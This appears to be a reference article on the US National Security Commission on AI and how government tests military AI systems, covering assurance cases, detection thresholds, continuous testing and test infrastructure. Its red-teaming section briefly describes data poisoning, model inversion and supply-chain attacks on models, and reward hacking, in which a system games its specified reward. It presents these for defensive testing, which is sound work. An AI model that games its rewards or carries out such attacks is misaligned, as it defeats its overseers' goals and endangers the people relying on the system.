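# The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and government capacity to test AI

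## The commission and the testing problem it found

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was an independent federal commission that advised the US president and Congress on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2018 to 2021. Its final report, published in March 2021, covered topics ranging from microchips to immigration. It also found that defense and intelligence agencies wanted to use AI but had no adequate way to find out whether a given system would do its job. The commission proposed new test methods, test ranges, measurement standards and technical staff to address this.

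Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, the annual law that sets US defense policy. According to the preface of NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress asked for advice on national competitiveness, research funding, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, data standards and several other matters. Testing is not on that list. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) explains that the chapter covering testing grew largely out of the commission's working group on ethics and responsible AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired that group.

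Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services and Andrew Moore of Google, so several commissioners came from companies with computing services to sell to the government.

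The commissioners published their work in stages because they thought AI was moving too fast to wait for a final report. They sent Congress an interim report in November 2019 and NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* in March 2020. They issued more recommendations in July 2020, with the first version of the working group's test practices as an appendix, and in October, in NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*. A draft of the final report followed in January 2021. All 15 members approved the final text, which they submitted on March 1, 2021. By then Congress had written some of the earlier proposals into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021.

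NSCAI's 751-page *Final report* (2021) contains 16 chapters of argument, a set of "Blueprints for Action" with detailed steps for particular departments, and draft legislation that Congress could use. The commission spent its last months promoting these proposals and closed on October 1, 2021.

### Testing in the service of speed

The commission's main purpose was to get AI into use faster. In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that opens the final report, Schmidt and Work wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They wanted the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the military, according to the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, this included shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that understands the technology, faster purchasing and budgeting, and new concepts for fighting with AI. The commissioners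 were in a hurry because they believed China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade. Inside Defense noted at the time that they approached most of their subjects in terms of that competition.

The commission treated testing as a condition of adoption. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the web summary of the report's seventh chapter, NSCAI reasoned that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. On this view, a military that skips testing saves time at first but loses it later, when a visible failure turns its own people against the technology. In the January 2021 *Draft Final Report*, the commissioners borrowed the basketball coach John Wooden's maxim "be quick, but don't hurry." They also warned that delay would leave American troops more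 vulnerable and working with outdated equipment.

The two aims are harder to combine than the maxim makes them look. An obvious way for an office with a 2025 deadline to save time is to shorten the test schedule. Jack Shanahan, who had been the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned about this in 2025, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He said that if the armed forces persuade themselves that they will lose to China unless they field a system as fast as possible, they will find out on the battlefield, against an enemy trying to defeat it, that it does not work as intended.

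### What testers do

Defense engineers use the term TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) for the work that produces evidence about whether a system does what it should. Testers collect data, and evaluators compare the measured performance with what they expected, so that somebody can make a decision. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it serves its user's real need.

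The last two are easy to confuse, but an invented example shows the difference. A piece of software picks out missile launchers in drone video. Its specification requires it to find at least 95 percent of launchers and to raise a false alarm on no more than 2 percent of other vehicles. Engineers run it on 1,000 labeled images, 100 showing launchers and 900 showing other vehicles. It finds 95 of the launchers and wrongly flags 18 of the other vehicles, so it meets the specification, and 84 percent of its alarms (95 out of 113) are correct.

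Now the drone flies over a region with 10,000 vehicles, of which only 10 are launchers. With the same error rates, the software finds nine or ten launchers and raises about 200 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in twenty is correct, and an analyst who has to check each one may well switch the software off. The software passed verification but failed validation because the mix of vehicles in the test images was unlike the mix on the ground. Horvitz and colleagues therefore wanted error rates from test data that represent the place of use.

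Developmental and operational testing differ in when they happen and who does them. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. For the drone software, it would include the run over labeled images, checks that the software works with the camera and the radio link, and flights over a test range with parked trucks. Operational testing comes before the military fields the system, and has typical users try it in realistic conditions. For the drone software, that would mean an ordinary crew dealing with bad weather, camouflage nets, and too little time. As Horvitz and colleagues pointed out, the commission used the word "testing" for all of this, whatever the phase.

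### Why the old sequence did not fit machine learning

The US Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two separate, consecutive phases, developmental and then operational. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the procedure. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to the developmental phase. Once a system passes both, the Air Force clears it for use, declaring an initial operating capability and then, often several years later, a full one. At that point testing and development are complete. The study's committee found that this procedure had worked well for some 70 years but concluded that it fails for AI.

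The procedure assumes that crews will fly what the testers examined, in conditions that somebody foresaw. That assumption is reasonable for an airframe, but machine learning, the family of methods in which a program learns its behavior from examples, undermines nearly every part of it.

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and a tester can often trace a failure to a particular line. Software that recognizes missile launchers in images is harder to test because nobody writes its rules. A training process adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters until the software labels its training images correctly, and engineers can rarely read a rule back out of the result. The data therefore matter as much as the code, in the judgment of Horvitz and colleagues, and testers have to track versions of both. They also observed that people mostly discover how well such a system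 can perform by experiment, and seldom predict it by analysis. As a result, testers can infer less from each test about cases they haven't tried. If a missile flies true at 20 kilometers and at 40, physics gives good grounds for expecting it to do so at 30. No comparable law predicts how a classifier will label an image that is similar to two it has already labeled correctly. An opponent can exploit this, because small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier give a quite different answer.

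The missing rule also leaves testers without a full specification. A requirement can state an error rate, but it cannot list every angle, paint scheme, shadow and decoy under which the rate should hold. In practice, testers use a collection of labeled examples in place of a full description, so the test misses whatever the collectors left out. The summary of the same study, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), describes knowing which requirements to test against as a "fundamental and persistent challenge."

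Software trained on desert images may fail in snow. The National Academies committee considered it certain that any AI model in military use would eventually encounter something missing from its training data. It gave the example of a model that mislabels an object because no such object appeared in that data. If the label is used in a targeting decision, people may die as a result. The commission called such systems "brittle." They can work well up to some limit and then fail abruptly, and that limit is hard to predict.

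The usual fix is to retrain the model with images from the new setting. But retraining can change the software's behavior anywhere, including on images that the old version handled correctly, so the earlier test results no longer fully apply. A model in the field may need retraining repeatedly. Developmental and operational testing can then no longer be separated, because the system is in use and under development at the same time. Retraining can also affect other parts of a larger system. Horvitz and colleagues described a chain in which a classifier feeds a tool that ranks targets, which feeds a tool that matches weapons to them. Improving one model in such a chain can make the whole chain perform worse, for instance when the later tools had adapted to the old model's mistakes.

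NSCAI concluded from difficulties like these that the TEVV of older systems was "not sufficient" and that the government needed "an entirely new type of TEVV." The consulting firm WestExec had reached much the same diagnosis in an October 2020 report on testing machine learning for the Pentagon. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that hosted a discussion of the report, listed brittleness and the availability of data among the problems the report identified. The National Academies committee endorsed the commission's recommendation for continuous testing but thought less had to change, because it held that the basic principles of systems engineering apply to AI as they do to aircraft.

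The committee probably had the stronger argument. The drone software needs error rates, representative samples and trials with real crews, all of which are old tools. Machine learning changes how long a test result stays valid and how far it applies beyond the cases tested. That is still a large change, and testing practice has been slow to adapt. In 2023 the committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, later outlined a general standard for TEVV of AI but deliberately left out specific methods because it considered them still in flux. By September 2025, DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, which covers developmental testing, did list continuous testing and adversarial testing among its techniques.

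### The AI the commission had in view

The drone example is close to what the commissioners had in mind. Their legal definition of AI covered almost anything, including systems "designed to think or act like a human." But when they described how AI fails, they named systems for perception and classification, and they counted failures as false positives and false negatives. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, an introductory chapter of NSCAI's final report, describes the machine learning of the time as trained for narrow tasks, dependent on large amounts of labeled data, and hard to transfer to related problems. This was a fair account of most of the AI then in military use or under consideration.

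The commissioners had noticed that language models were different. The same chapter mentions recent systems that could produce text "almost indistinguishable from human prose," an advance that few people would have predicted five years earlier, and a footnote cites *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3. They used this example to show how hard AI is to forecast. They did not explore what it meant for testing, though the paper gave them reason to. Its main result was that a single model, trained only to predict text, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a handful of examples in its input, with no retraining. This is hard to reconcile with the description of machine learning as narrow and dependent on large amounts of labeled data. In fairness, GPT-3 was unreliable, few people had used it, and ChatGPT was still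 20 months away when the final report came out.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes foundation models as large systems whose training on diverse data lets them apply what they learned in one context to another. Models of this general kind have dominated discussion of AI since late 2022. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things that nobody intended it to do, such as helping a novice break into a computer network.

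## Justified confidence and the recommended test practices

The commission asked agencies for "justified confidence" in an AI system rather than proof that it would not fail. It took the phrase from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international standard for engineers who have to show that a system has a required property, such as safety. The edition that the commission cited, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The commission also adopted the standard's principle that people need such grounds before they depend on a system, and need stronger grounds the more heavily they depend on it. A program that sorts a supply depot's email can go into service after a short trial, because its mistakes do little harm and somebody will notice them. Software that tells a ship's crew whether an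 approaching object is a missile needs far more evidence.

Confidence in this sense comes in degrees, and the commission left this question to the people who use AI: "In the given circumstance, how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" The answer depends on how serious the machine's mistakes would be and how well people would manage without it. The commissioners observed that people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others, and good evidence should correct both errors.

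Jane Pinelis, who ran AI testing at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made a similar point at a webinar covered by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. She wanted users to know where testers had tried a system, what it did well and badly there, and where nobody had tried it, rather than give it "blind trust." By September 2022, the term "justified confidence" was common enough to be the subject of a three-day workshop on what it meant for the Army. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) summarizes the workshop.

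### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers who follow the standard set out their grounds for confidence in an assurance case, a document that connects a claim to evidence through explicit reasoning. The claim is a true-or-false statement that some property of a system stays within given limits, with a given uncertainty, for a stated period and under stated conditions.

Suppose a piece of software searches sonar images of the seabed for mines. An engineer might claim that until the end of September, in a particular bay with a sandy bottom, version 4 of the software will find at least 90 percent of the mines, and that testers have 95 percent confidence in that figure. "The software is reliable" cannot serve as a claim, because nobody could settle whether it is true.

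The argument then breaks this claim into smaller ones that somebody can check:

- Version 4 found 190 of the 200 mines in a test. The evidence is a test report.
- The test images resemble those that the sonar will record in the bay. The evidence is a comparison of the two seabeds.
- The ships carry the version that the testers examined. The evidence is a record of the installed software.

The engineer also lists the assumptions, for instance that nobody lays a new type of mine before October. With everything written down, a critic can challenge a particular step in the argument. If the bay turns out to have a muddy bottom, the test report is still accurate but no longer supports the claim.

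ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, an earlier edition of the companion standard on assurance cases, covers what a case must contain and how its parts connect, but sets no requirements for the quality of the contents, so a well-organized case can still be a bad one. The standard that the commission cited also leaves methods of measurement to more specialized standards, and its scope excludes services that someone operates on an ongoing basis. That exclusion fits badly with the commission's wish for testing throughout a system's life. In December 2025 a second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), replaced the 2019 text. It revised definitions but kept the structure of claims, arguments and evidence.

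Horvitz and colleagues did not ask agencies to write assurance cases. Most of what they recommended would, however, produce the evidence for one.

### Records of data and tests

By 2020 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had both adopted ethical principles for AI. The Pentagon's list required systems to be "traceable" and "reliable," among other things, but engineers need more specific requirements than these. NSCAI offered the test practices in its *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020) as a way to turn such principles into concrete actions. The final report includes an abridged version, listed in NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints*. Horvitz and colleagues published the full text, which they called "a floor, rather than a ceiling," in April 2021.

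The commission wanted at least the defense, homeland security, energy, state and health departments, the FBI and the intelligence agencies to adopt the practices. In its *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), it asked them to hold purchased systems to the same standard as those they built, and to make bidders state goals in line with the practices. Otherwise, an agency could have avoided the practices by buying from a contractor. The commission could only recommend these measures, though the Pentagon later adopted several of the practices in its own guidance.

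Before there is anything to test, an agency first works out what would count as success in the mission, how the system might fail and what the consequences of each failure would be. It may conclude at this stage that AI is the wrong tool.

If the project goes ahead, Horvitz and colleagues wanted its engineers to keep records of five things:

- **Data:** where the training and test data came from, why and how somebody collected them, who labeled them, and what they are unsuitable for.
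- **Model:** the algorithm, the model's characteristics and its intended uses.
- **Connections:** which other systems it depends on, and which depend on it.
- **Tests:** the methods, the measures, the results and the assumptions behind them, including whether the test data were real or simulated.
- **Maintenance:** when the system needs retesting or retraining, in particular if it moves to a new setting or keeps learning in use.

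The caveats about reuse address a common way for software to go wrong, in which engineers reuse a data set collected for a different purpose without knowing its gaps. The commission suggested that a system might carry a label, as a medicine does, naming the narrow task for which engineers had designed and tested it.

The practices also include logging what the system did in operation and who was using it, because records of how it was built are not enough to explain an accident. If a soldier uses an AI-enabled weapon and the result breaks the law of war, an investigator should be able to reconstruct what happened. Logging takes bandwidth, computing power and storage, and an opponent who gets into the logs can learn how the algorithm works and plan an attack on it. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledged both problems but still thought logging necessary.

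### Choosing a threshold

Software that classifies objects usually gives each one a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also causes more false alarms. The right setting depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, so Horvitz and colleagues treated the choice as a value judgment that people should make deliberately and write down.

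Suppose the sonar software examines 10,000 objects on the seabed, of which 100 are mines. Its sensitivity, the share of mines that it flags, is 95 percent. Its specificity, the share of harmless objects that it does not flag, is also 95 percent. It flags 95 mines and misses five. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 harmless objects, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 percent, are right. A diver who checks an alarm will find a harmless object, such as a rock or an oil drum, about five times out of six.

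The general formula, with *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and *r* for the share of objects that are mines, is:

share of alarms that are right = *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*))

When mines are rare, the second term in the denominator dominates, which is also why most of the missile-launcher software's alarms were false. Specificity would have to rise from 95 to about 99 percent, with sensitivity unchanged, for half the alarms in this example to be right. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a system, because a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99 percent of all objects correctly, compared with 95 percent for the software.

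If the engineers raise the threshold so that sensitivity falls to 80 percent and specificity rises to 99.5 percent, the software flags 80 mines and about 50 harmless objects. About 62 percent of its alarms are then right, but it misses 20 mines instead of five. With the same software and seabed, this setting is probably better for a quick survey of a large area with only a few divers, but it is much worse for clearing a channel that troop ships will use the next morning.

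Horvitz and colleagues recommended that operators also learn what false positives, sensitivity and specificity mean, and that testers explain results to them in terms of probability. Testers could describe the same software as "95 percent accurate" or say that "one alarm in six is real", but only the second description helps a diver.

### Blind spots, fairness and benchmarks

An average error rate can hide a group of cases where a system nearly always fails. Testers therefore have to look for blind spots, such as a type of mine missing from the training images. They do this by varying the test data in realistic ways and reporting results separately for different conditions. They also have to keep the test images from the developers, because a model may have memorized the images it trained on. Horvitz and colleagues cautioned that even a careful test set may not fully represent real use.

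Tests for fairness apply the same idea to groups of people. *Key Considerations* gives the example of a military health project that analyzed personnel data to identify service members who were close to becoming ineligible for service. The project risked repeating the failure of a commercial system that chose patients for extra care. That system had processed the records of millions of Americans and produced a substantially worse outcome for Black patients than for white ones.

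Fairness has no single definition, and sometimes a system cannot satisfy two reasonable definitions at once. In an invented example, software screens two groups of 1,000 service members for a medical condition that 100 people in group A have and 50 in group B. Its sensitivity and specificity are 90 percent for both groups, so a healthy person has the same chance of a false flag in either group, and by one definition the software treats the groups equally. In group A it flags 90 people correctly and 90 wrongly, so half its flags are right. In group B it flags 45 correctly and 95 wrongly, so only about a third are right, and a flag is much weaker evidence of the condition. If the engineers adjusted the thresholds until flags were equally reliable, the error rates would differ between the groups. The recommended practice is to choose a definition together with the people affected, record the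 reasons for the choice and keep checking the results after the system enters service.

The practices also call for benchmarks that show whether a system matches or beats the best performance available at the time. In many national security tasks, that means the performance of a trained person, or of a person working with older equipment. This comparison can count in a system's favor. For example, software that misses 10 percent of mines would be an improvement if tired sonar operators missed 20 percent.

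### People, machines and chains of systems

Most military AI gives its results to a person, whose response decides what happens. Horvitz and colleagues therefore recommended testing the human-machine team as a whole. Suppose an experienced operator without software finds 85 of 100 mines. The software flags 95, but five in six of its alarms are false, so the operator gets used to dismissing alarms and dismisses a fifth of the real ones. The team finds 76 mines, fewer than the operator would have found alone, even though a test of the software by itself would have predicted an improvement.

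Designers sometimes count on a human in the loop to catch the machine's errors, but people often defer to computer results and begin approving them without checking. Intelligence research cited in *Key Considerations* found that even the order in which a screen presents information can sway an analyst's conclusion. A person who suddenly has to take over from a machine may also freeze. The remedies include displays that show a confidence level for each result and warn users when conditions differ from those in training. A second expert can also audit a sample of the team's decisions.

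Software also has to work with other software, and improving one model can damage a chain of them, as described earlier. Horvitz and colleagues classed such faults as "emergent" behavior, meaning behavior that arises from the interaction of parts and that no part shows alone. Composed systems often fail because one component relies on an assumption that nobody has tested. The developers of a tool that plans routes for divers may assume, for instance, that it will never receive more than 200 alarms a day. The recommended stress tests check such assumptions with extreme inputs and unusual patterns of use.

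These tests will miss some combinations of systems, such as when a commander connects an American system to an ally's during an operation. Monitoring then has to catch some of the problems that testing would have found. For systems whose failure would have severe consequences, the practices also call for a design that detects errors and falls back to a simpler, safer mode. Testers then have to check that the fallback works.

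### How long a test result lasts

A second invented calculation shows how much testing a strong claim needs. Suppose the underwater drone that carries the sonar has to find its own way back to the ship, and the navy wants to know how often it will get lost. Testers send it out *n* times and it comes back every time. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the testers need enough trips to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

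(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1 percent, the formula gives 298.07, so the testers need 299 trips without a failure. For 0.1 percent, they need 2,995. When *p* is small, the answer is close to 3/*p*, so a limit of one failure in a million would require about three million trips. If the drone gets lost once, the requirement for the 1 percent limit rises to 473 trips.

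Here, "95 percent confidence" means only that a drone that fails on at least 1 percent of trips would complete 299 trips without a failure at most 5 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that one trip does not affect the next, that the trips are a fair sample of those the drone will make in service, and that the drone stays the same.

A test result applies only to conditions like those tested. Suppose the drone gets lost on 0.1 percent of trips in calm water and 10 percent in strong currents, but the testers work only in calm water. It has about a 74 percent chance of passing the 299-trip test. If the navy then sends it to a strait where one trip in five meets a strong current, its overall failure rate there will be about 2.1 percent, more than twice the limit it appeared to meet. The testers' arithmetic was correct, but their trips provided no evidence about how the drone performs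 in strong currents.

An update has the same effect, since the 299 trips tested only one version of the software. With a conventional program, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only the display and not navigation, so the old trials still count. They usually can't show this for a retrained model. If the navy updated the drone every month and wanted to renew the 1 percent claim each time, it would need 3,588 failure-free trips a year. It would probably do most of them in a simulator, and would then need evidence that the simulator's currents were realistic.

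This is why a claim in the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard includes a duration and a set of conditions, and why Horvitz and colleagues wanted testing to continue after a system enters service. They recommended repeating tests for each new deployment and each new class of task, and monitoring in between by recording the system's inputs and outputs in detail and watching for changes in either. If the sonar images start to look unlike the training images, engineers can act before errors accumulate. But monitoring cannot replace testing beforehand when failures are rare and disastrous, because it may give no warning before the first failure.

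### Red teaming

All these tests sample the conditions that a system will probably meet, but an enemy looks for the conditions in which it fails. The commission therefore recommended red teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to make a system fail or break its rules. Horvitz and colleagues applied it to two kinds of failure.

Attackers cause intentional failures. In data poisoning, the attacker adds doctored examples to the training data so that the model learns something false. In model inversion, the attacker sends a model carefully chosen queries and uses its answers to infer secret features that it uses. In a supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with a model while an agency is downloading it. An opponent can also attack a system that learns by pursuing a reward, steering it step by step into a situation that suits the opponent.

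Unintentional failures happen without an adversary's involvement. NSCAI gave the example of reward hacking, in which a system earns the reward its designers specified without doing what they wanted. If engineers reward the sonar drone for the area it covers per hour, it may learn to travel fast at a height from which the sonar detects nothing. Another example is distributional shift, in which a system that did well in one environment fails in another, like the drone in the strait.

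The practices call for a team to test defenses against attackers by attacking the system creatively and persistently. The team should also attack the organization around the system, since it may be easier to fool the person who approves the training data than to fool the model. It should also try to make the system break the rules for appropriate behavior. For unintentional failures, the practices recommend testing the system under a thorough list of realistic conditions. They also advise agencies to keep an accurate inventory of components from outside suppliers and have a plan for when someone finds a flaw in one. Simulation, synthetic data, and altered copies of real data, such as flipped or cropped images, help with both attacks and unintentional failures.

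The advice on unintentional failures differs little from ordinary good testing. A list of realistic conditions contains only what its writers thought of, and a red team is meant to find what they missed. The advice on attackers is more distinctive, but Horvitz and colleagues left open how much access the team should have to a model's inner workings, how long it should keep trying, and whether a program must fix what the team finds. These choices largely determine how much confidence a test with no failures justifies. The formula for failure-free trials does not help here, because a red team picks its cases for their difficulty. Breaking a system in 40 of 100 attempts does not mean that it will fail 40 percent of the time in use. If the team cannot break the system, that may be because the system is robust or because the team is not skilled enough.

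Because few people had the skills for this work, the practices suggest shared red teams that serve many AI projects, at the level of a military service, an intelligence agency or higher. A team that has attacked ten image classifiers will know where to start on the eleventh, and small programs could never hire such people themselves. A shared team is also less likely to go easy on a project, because its members do not depend on that project's success. But they will know less about each mission, so they would need help from people who know how an enemy in that setting behaves.

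### What the working group left to research

Horvitz and colleagues ended each part of their document with a list of work that remained to be done, and some of the practices depend on that work. Their first recommendation on system performance was that agencies use regularly updated standards for testing and reporting, but they also wrote that significant work was still needed to decide what to measure. There were no common metrics for whether an AI system would perform as intended, and the measures would have to differ by application. They also asked for standard ways to test for intentional and unintentional failures, and for model data sets on which agencies could compare results.

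Persistent testing was another gap. The practices call for it, but the working group wanted research on how to carry it out through repeated cycles of development and use, and on how to gain confidence in systems made up of several interacting AI components. The drone calculation shows why this is difficult. An agency cannot repeat thousands of trials after every update, so it needs a way to decide which old results still hold, and no general method for this existed in 2021.

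There were good practices for keeping logs of AI systems, but no standards. Some industries, such as nuclear power, have functional safety standards that specify in detail which records an operator must keep. Without an equivalent for AI, two contractors could both claim to keep an audit trail but record quite different things. According to NSCAI, vendors were asking the government for clearer requirements.

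Interpretability, the attempt to explain why a model produced a given result, was the least settled subject. Under the practices, agencies should use methods that support it and fit the explanation to the audience, since an operator with seconds to decide needs something different from an engineer looking for a fault. Horvitz and colleagues also called for research into whether the existing tools work, and for ways to measure whether an explanation is reliable and whether people can understand it. Until such measures exist, an explanation is weak evidence in an assurance case, because it may persuade an operator without being true.

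### A framework without a pass mark

The practices' most serious weakness is that they cover what agencies should consider, measure and record, but set no minimum standard for how well a system must perform. An agency could record the sonar software's miss rate, test the software with real operators, have a red team attack it, and then put it into service no matter how high the miss rate was.

The commission did this because it wanted agencies to keep "the flexibility to craft policies and processes according to their specific needs," since the risks of an AI system depend largely on its context. The two settings of the sonar software support that view. A 20 percent miss rate may be acceptable in a survey but not in front of a troop ship, so any single threshold for mine-hunting software would be too strict for one job or too lax for the other. A single threshold for all national security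 AI would make even less sense.

Horvitz and colleagues also wanted policy to prohibit certain outcomes outright, such as violations of privacy or of the law of armed conflict, and engineers to identify further forbidden outcomes for each system. They asked for records of the acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives, and for experts to review those choices.

But the commission's reason supports setting different pass marks for different missions, and does not justify having none. The commission could have required each program to set its own mark before testing began, with approval from someone outside the program. That would have kept the flexibility and removed the main temptation, which is to see the results and then decide they are good enough. *Key Considerations* says only that such trade-offs require "someone or some organization to make a call." The commission took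 its central term from one part of a series of standards, and another part offers a model. As ISO/IEC/IEEE describes it, that part deals with integrity levels, which tie the demands on a system to the degree of risk.

Defense agencies have worked with fixed risk limits before. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces these limits to the first risk analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War. Those analyses established the levels of risk that society would accept, and evaluators now judge other defense systems against those levels. AI has no agreed levels, and the paper argues that setting them calls for democratic deliberation because they determine how much harm to human life is acceptable. On this view, the commission gave a decision that belongs to the public to the officials who wanted to use the technology.

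Horvitz and colleagues doubted that self-assessment would always be adequate and urged agencies to support oversight by Congress, but they also noted that no external body had the specific job of overseeing AI in national security. Without one, a program office under pressure to deliver would often decide how much confidence was enough.

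## Defense test infrastructure and the authority to approve AI systems

A program manager trying to follow the recommended practices in 2021 needed things few programs had, such as test software, a place to fly a drone that might get lost, and money for testing after delivery. The commission asked the Pentagon to provide them, but it was much vaguer about who should have the power to hold back a system that tested badly.

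### Four requests

In its final report, NSCAI asked the Department of Defense to:

- establish a TEVV framework and culture that integrate continuous testing
- make test tools and capabilities more readily available across the department
- update or create live, virtual and constructive test ranges for AI-enabled systems
- restructure the processes behind the requirements for designing, developing and testing systems

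The January 2021 draft did not include the request about requirements. In that draft, NSCAI urged the Pentagon to adopt a "sweeping package" of processes, methods and resources. In the final text, NSCAI asks it to "tailor and develop" its policies and capabilities as AI-enabled systems grow in number, scope and complexity. "Tailor" is milder, since a department can only tailor what it already has. But the added request about requirements goes further than anything in the draft, because officials write requirements before anyone builds or tests a system, and a bad requirement undermines all the testing that follows.

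The commission explained continuous testing on page 384 of its full report, in a passage the National Academies quoted in their 2023 study of the Air Force. The services were to test a system while specifying its requirements, developing it, deploying it, training people on it and maintaining it, and to monitor its behavior while it ran. For the software that picks out missile launchers in drone video, a tester would work with the officers drafting the specification and ask how each line could be checked. Engineers would run every new version against the same set of images overnight. Crews would report errors from training flights, and the software would keep records in the field that showed when the images began to change. None of this works if engineers see testers only as inspectors who arrive at the end, which is why the word "culture" belongs in the request.

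Shared testing tools save money and make results comparable. A program developing AI to detect trucks and one developing AI to detect submarines both need software that counts missed targets, adds fog or noise to test data, and compares versions of a model. If each builds its own, the government pays twice, and the two programs may define a "missed target" differently.

The terms live, virtual and constructive describe how much of a test is real. In a live test, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment. In a constructive test, the people are simulated too, and a human only sets up and starts the scenario. A test range can combine all three in one exercise. A real drone over the desert might receive radio reports about enemy vehicles that exist only in a computer, while a pilot in a simulator a thousand kilometers away flies a simulated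 aircraft.

Combining these kinds of test is attractive for AI because so many conditions matter. Suppose the drone software must handle six kinds of weather, eight kinds of terrain, five times of day, ten designs of decoy and four levels of radio jamming. That makes 9,600 combinations. A range that manages six flights a day would need 1,600 days, more than four years, to fly each one once, and one flight is too few to estimate an error rate. A constructive simulation can run every combination many times. Testers can then use their live flights where the simulation predicts trouble, and fly a random sample of the other combinations to check the simulation. If it predicted that the software would find 90 percent of the launchers and the software finds only 70 percent in the flights, the thousands of simulated results are much less reliable. Virtual tests also help, because the simulated operators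 in a constructive simulation don't get tired or start dismissing alarms unless a programmer thought to make them.

NSCAI added in a footnote that physical ranges would need better digital infrastructure to use digital twins. A digital twin is a detailed computer model of a particular physical system, kept up to date with data from that system.

Reforming requirements was the most ambitious request and the least developed. A specification written years in advance suits a radio better than a model that engineers will retrain every few months. The National Academies later suggested that the Air Force could link a proposed AI capability to a requirement the military had already approved, which would avoid a new round of approvals. It could also write AI requirements into established programs and put the AI tests into the master test plan of the weapon that would carry the software. Software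 that helps a fighter's radar sort out targets, for example, would go through testing as part of the fighter. Officials may lower a flexible requirement to match whatever the contractor delivers, but a program can guard against this by recording each change and the reason for it.

The draft also had a table of research that could support future military capabilities, including TEVV. In the near term, NSCAI expected a common framework for testing AI. In the long term, it hoped for ways to test fully autonomous systems that keep learning and monitor themselves, on ranges where groups of humans and machines operate together. The main difficulty listed in the table was knowing how much testing, and of what types, is enough to determine an acceptable level of risk for a given use. The commission was therefore asking the Pentagon to build a framework around a question that its own draft listed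 as unsolved. The framework was still worth building, since testers can agree on what to measure before they agree on how much testing is enough, but tools and ranges could not resolve the second question.

### Tools first, ranges later

The Pentagon was already seeking AI testing tools and services before the commission finished its work. According to Nelson (2020), the Defense Information Systems Agency asked companies in April 2020 for ideas for test software on behalf of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The software would serve the Joint Common Foundation, a platform JAIC was planning. In February 2021, a few weeks before the commission's final report, JAIC invited bids for AI testing services under a contract with a ceiling of more than $249 million. The contract was meant to support the Defense Department and "the entire U.S. government," according to Nextgov's *JAIC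 Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

The ceiling was the most that agencies could order, so it does not show how much testing they bought. JAIC planned to sign blanket purchase agreements with several suppliers, with terms settled in advance so that offices could order tests quickly. Jane Pinelis, JAIC's head of testing, hoped this would help projects cross the "valley of death," the gap in which promising prototypes run out of money before any military program adopts them.

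JAIC was then shifting from building AI products itself to preparing the rest of the department to use them. Jacqueline Tame, its acting deputy director, told Nextgov that the services were used to developing capabilities independently and that this habit prevented the department from adopting AI on a large scale. NSCAI noted in the January draft that JAIC's subcommittees on testing and responsible AI had also compared existing practices with the commission's recommended ones. The request for shared tools therefore supported people already trying to provide them.

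In 2022 the Pentagon merged JAIC into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over the test work. CDAO's main answer to the request for tools is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC. *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, a set of CDAO slides from August 2022, describes the aim as an interoperable set of software for testing many kinds of models. For example, one supplier's program could add fog to a set of images and pass them to another supplier's program, which would count the errors. According to *CDAO JATIC*, by the software company Kitware, the effort was needed because defense programs had been developing their own test tools, with little guarantee that these were mature or would work together.

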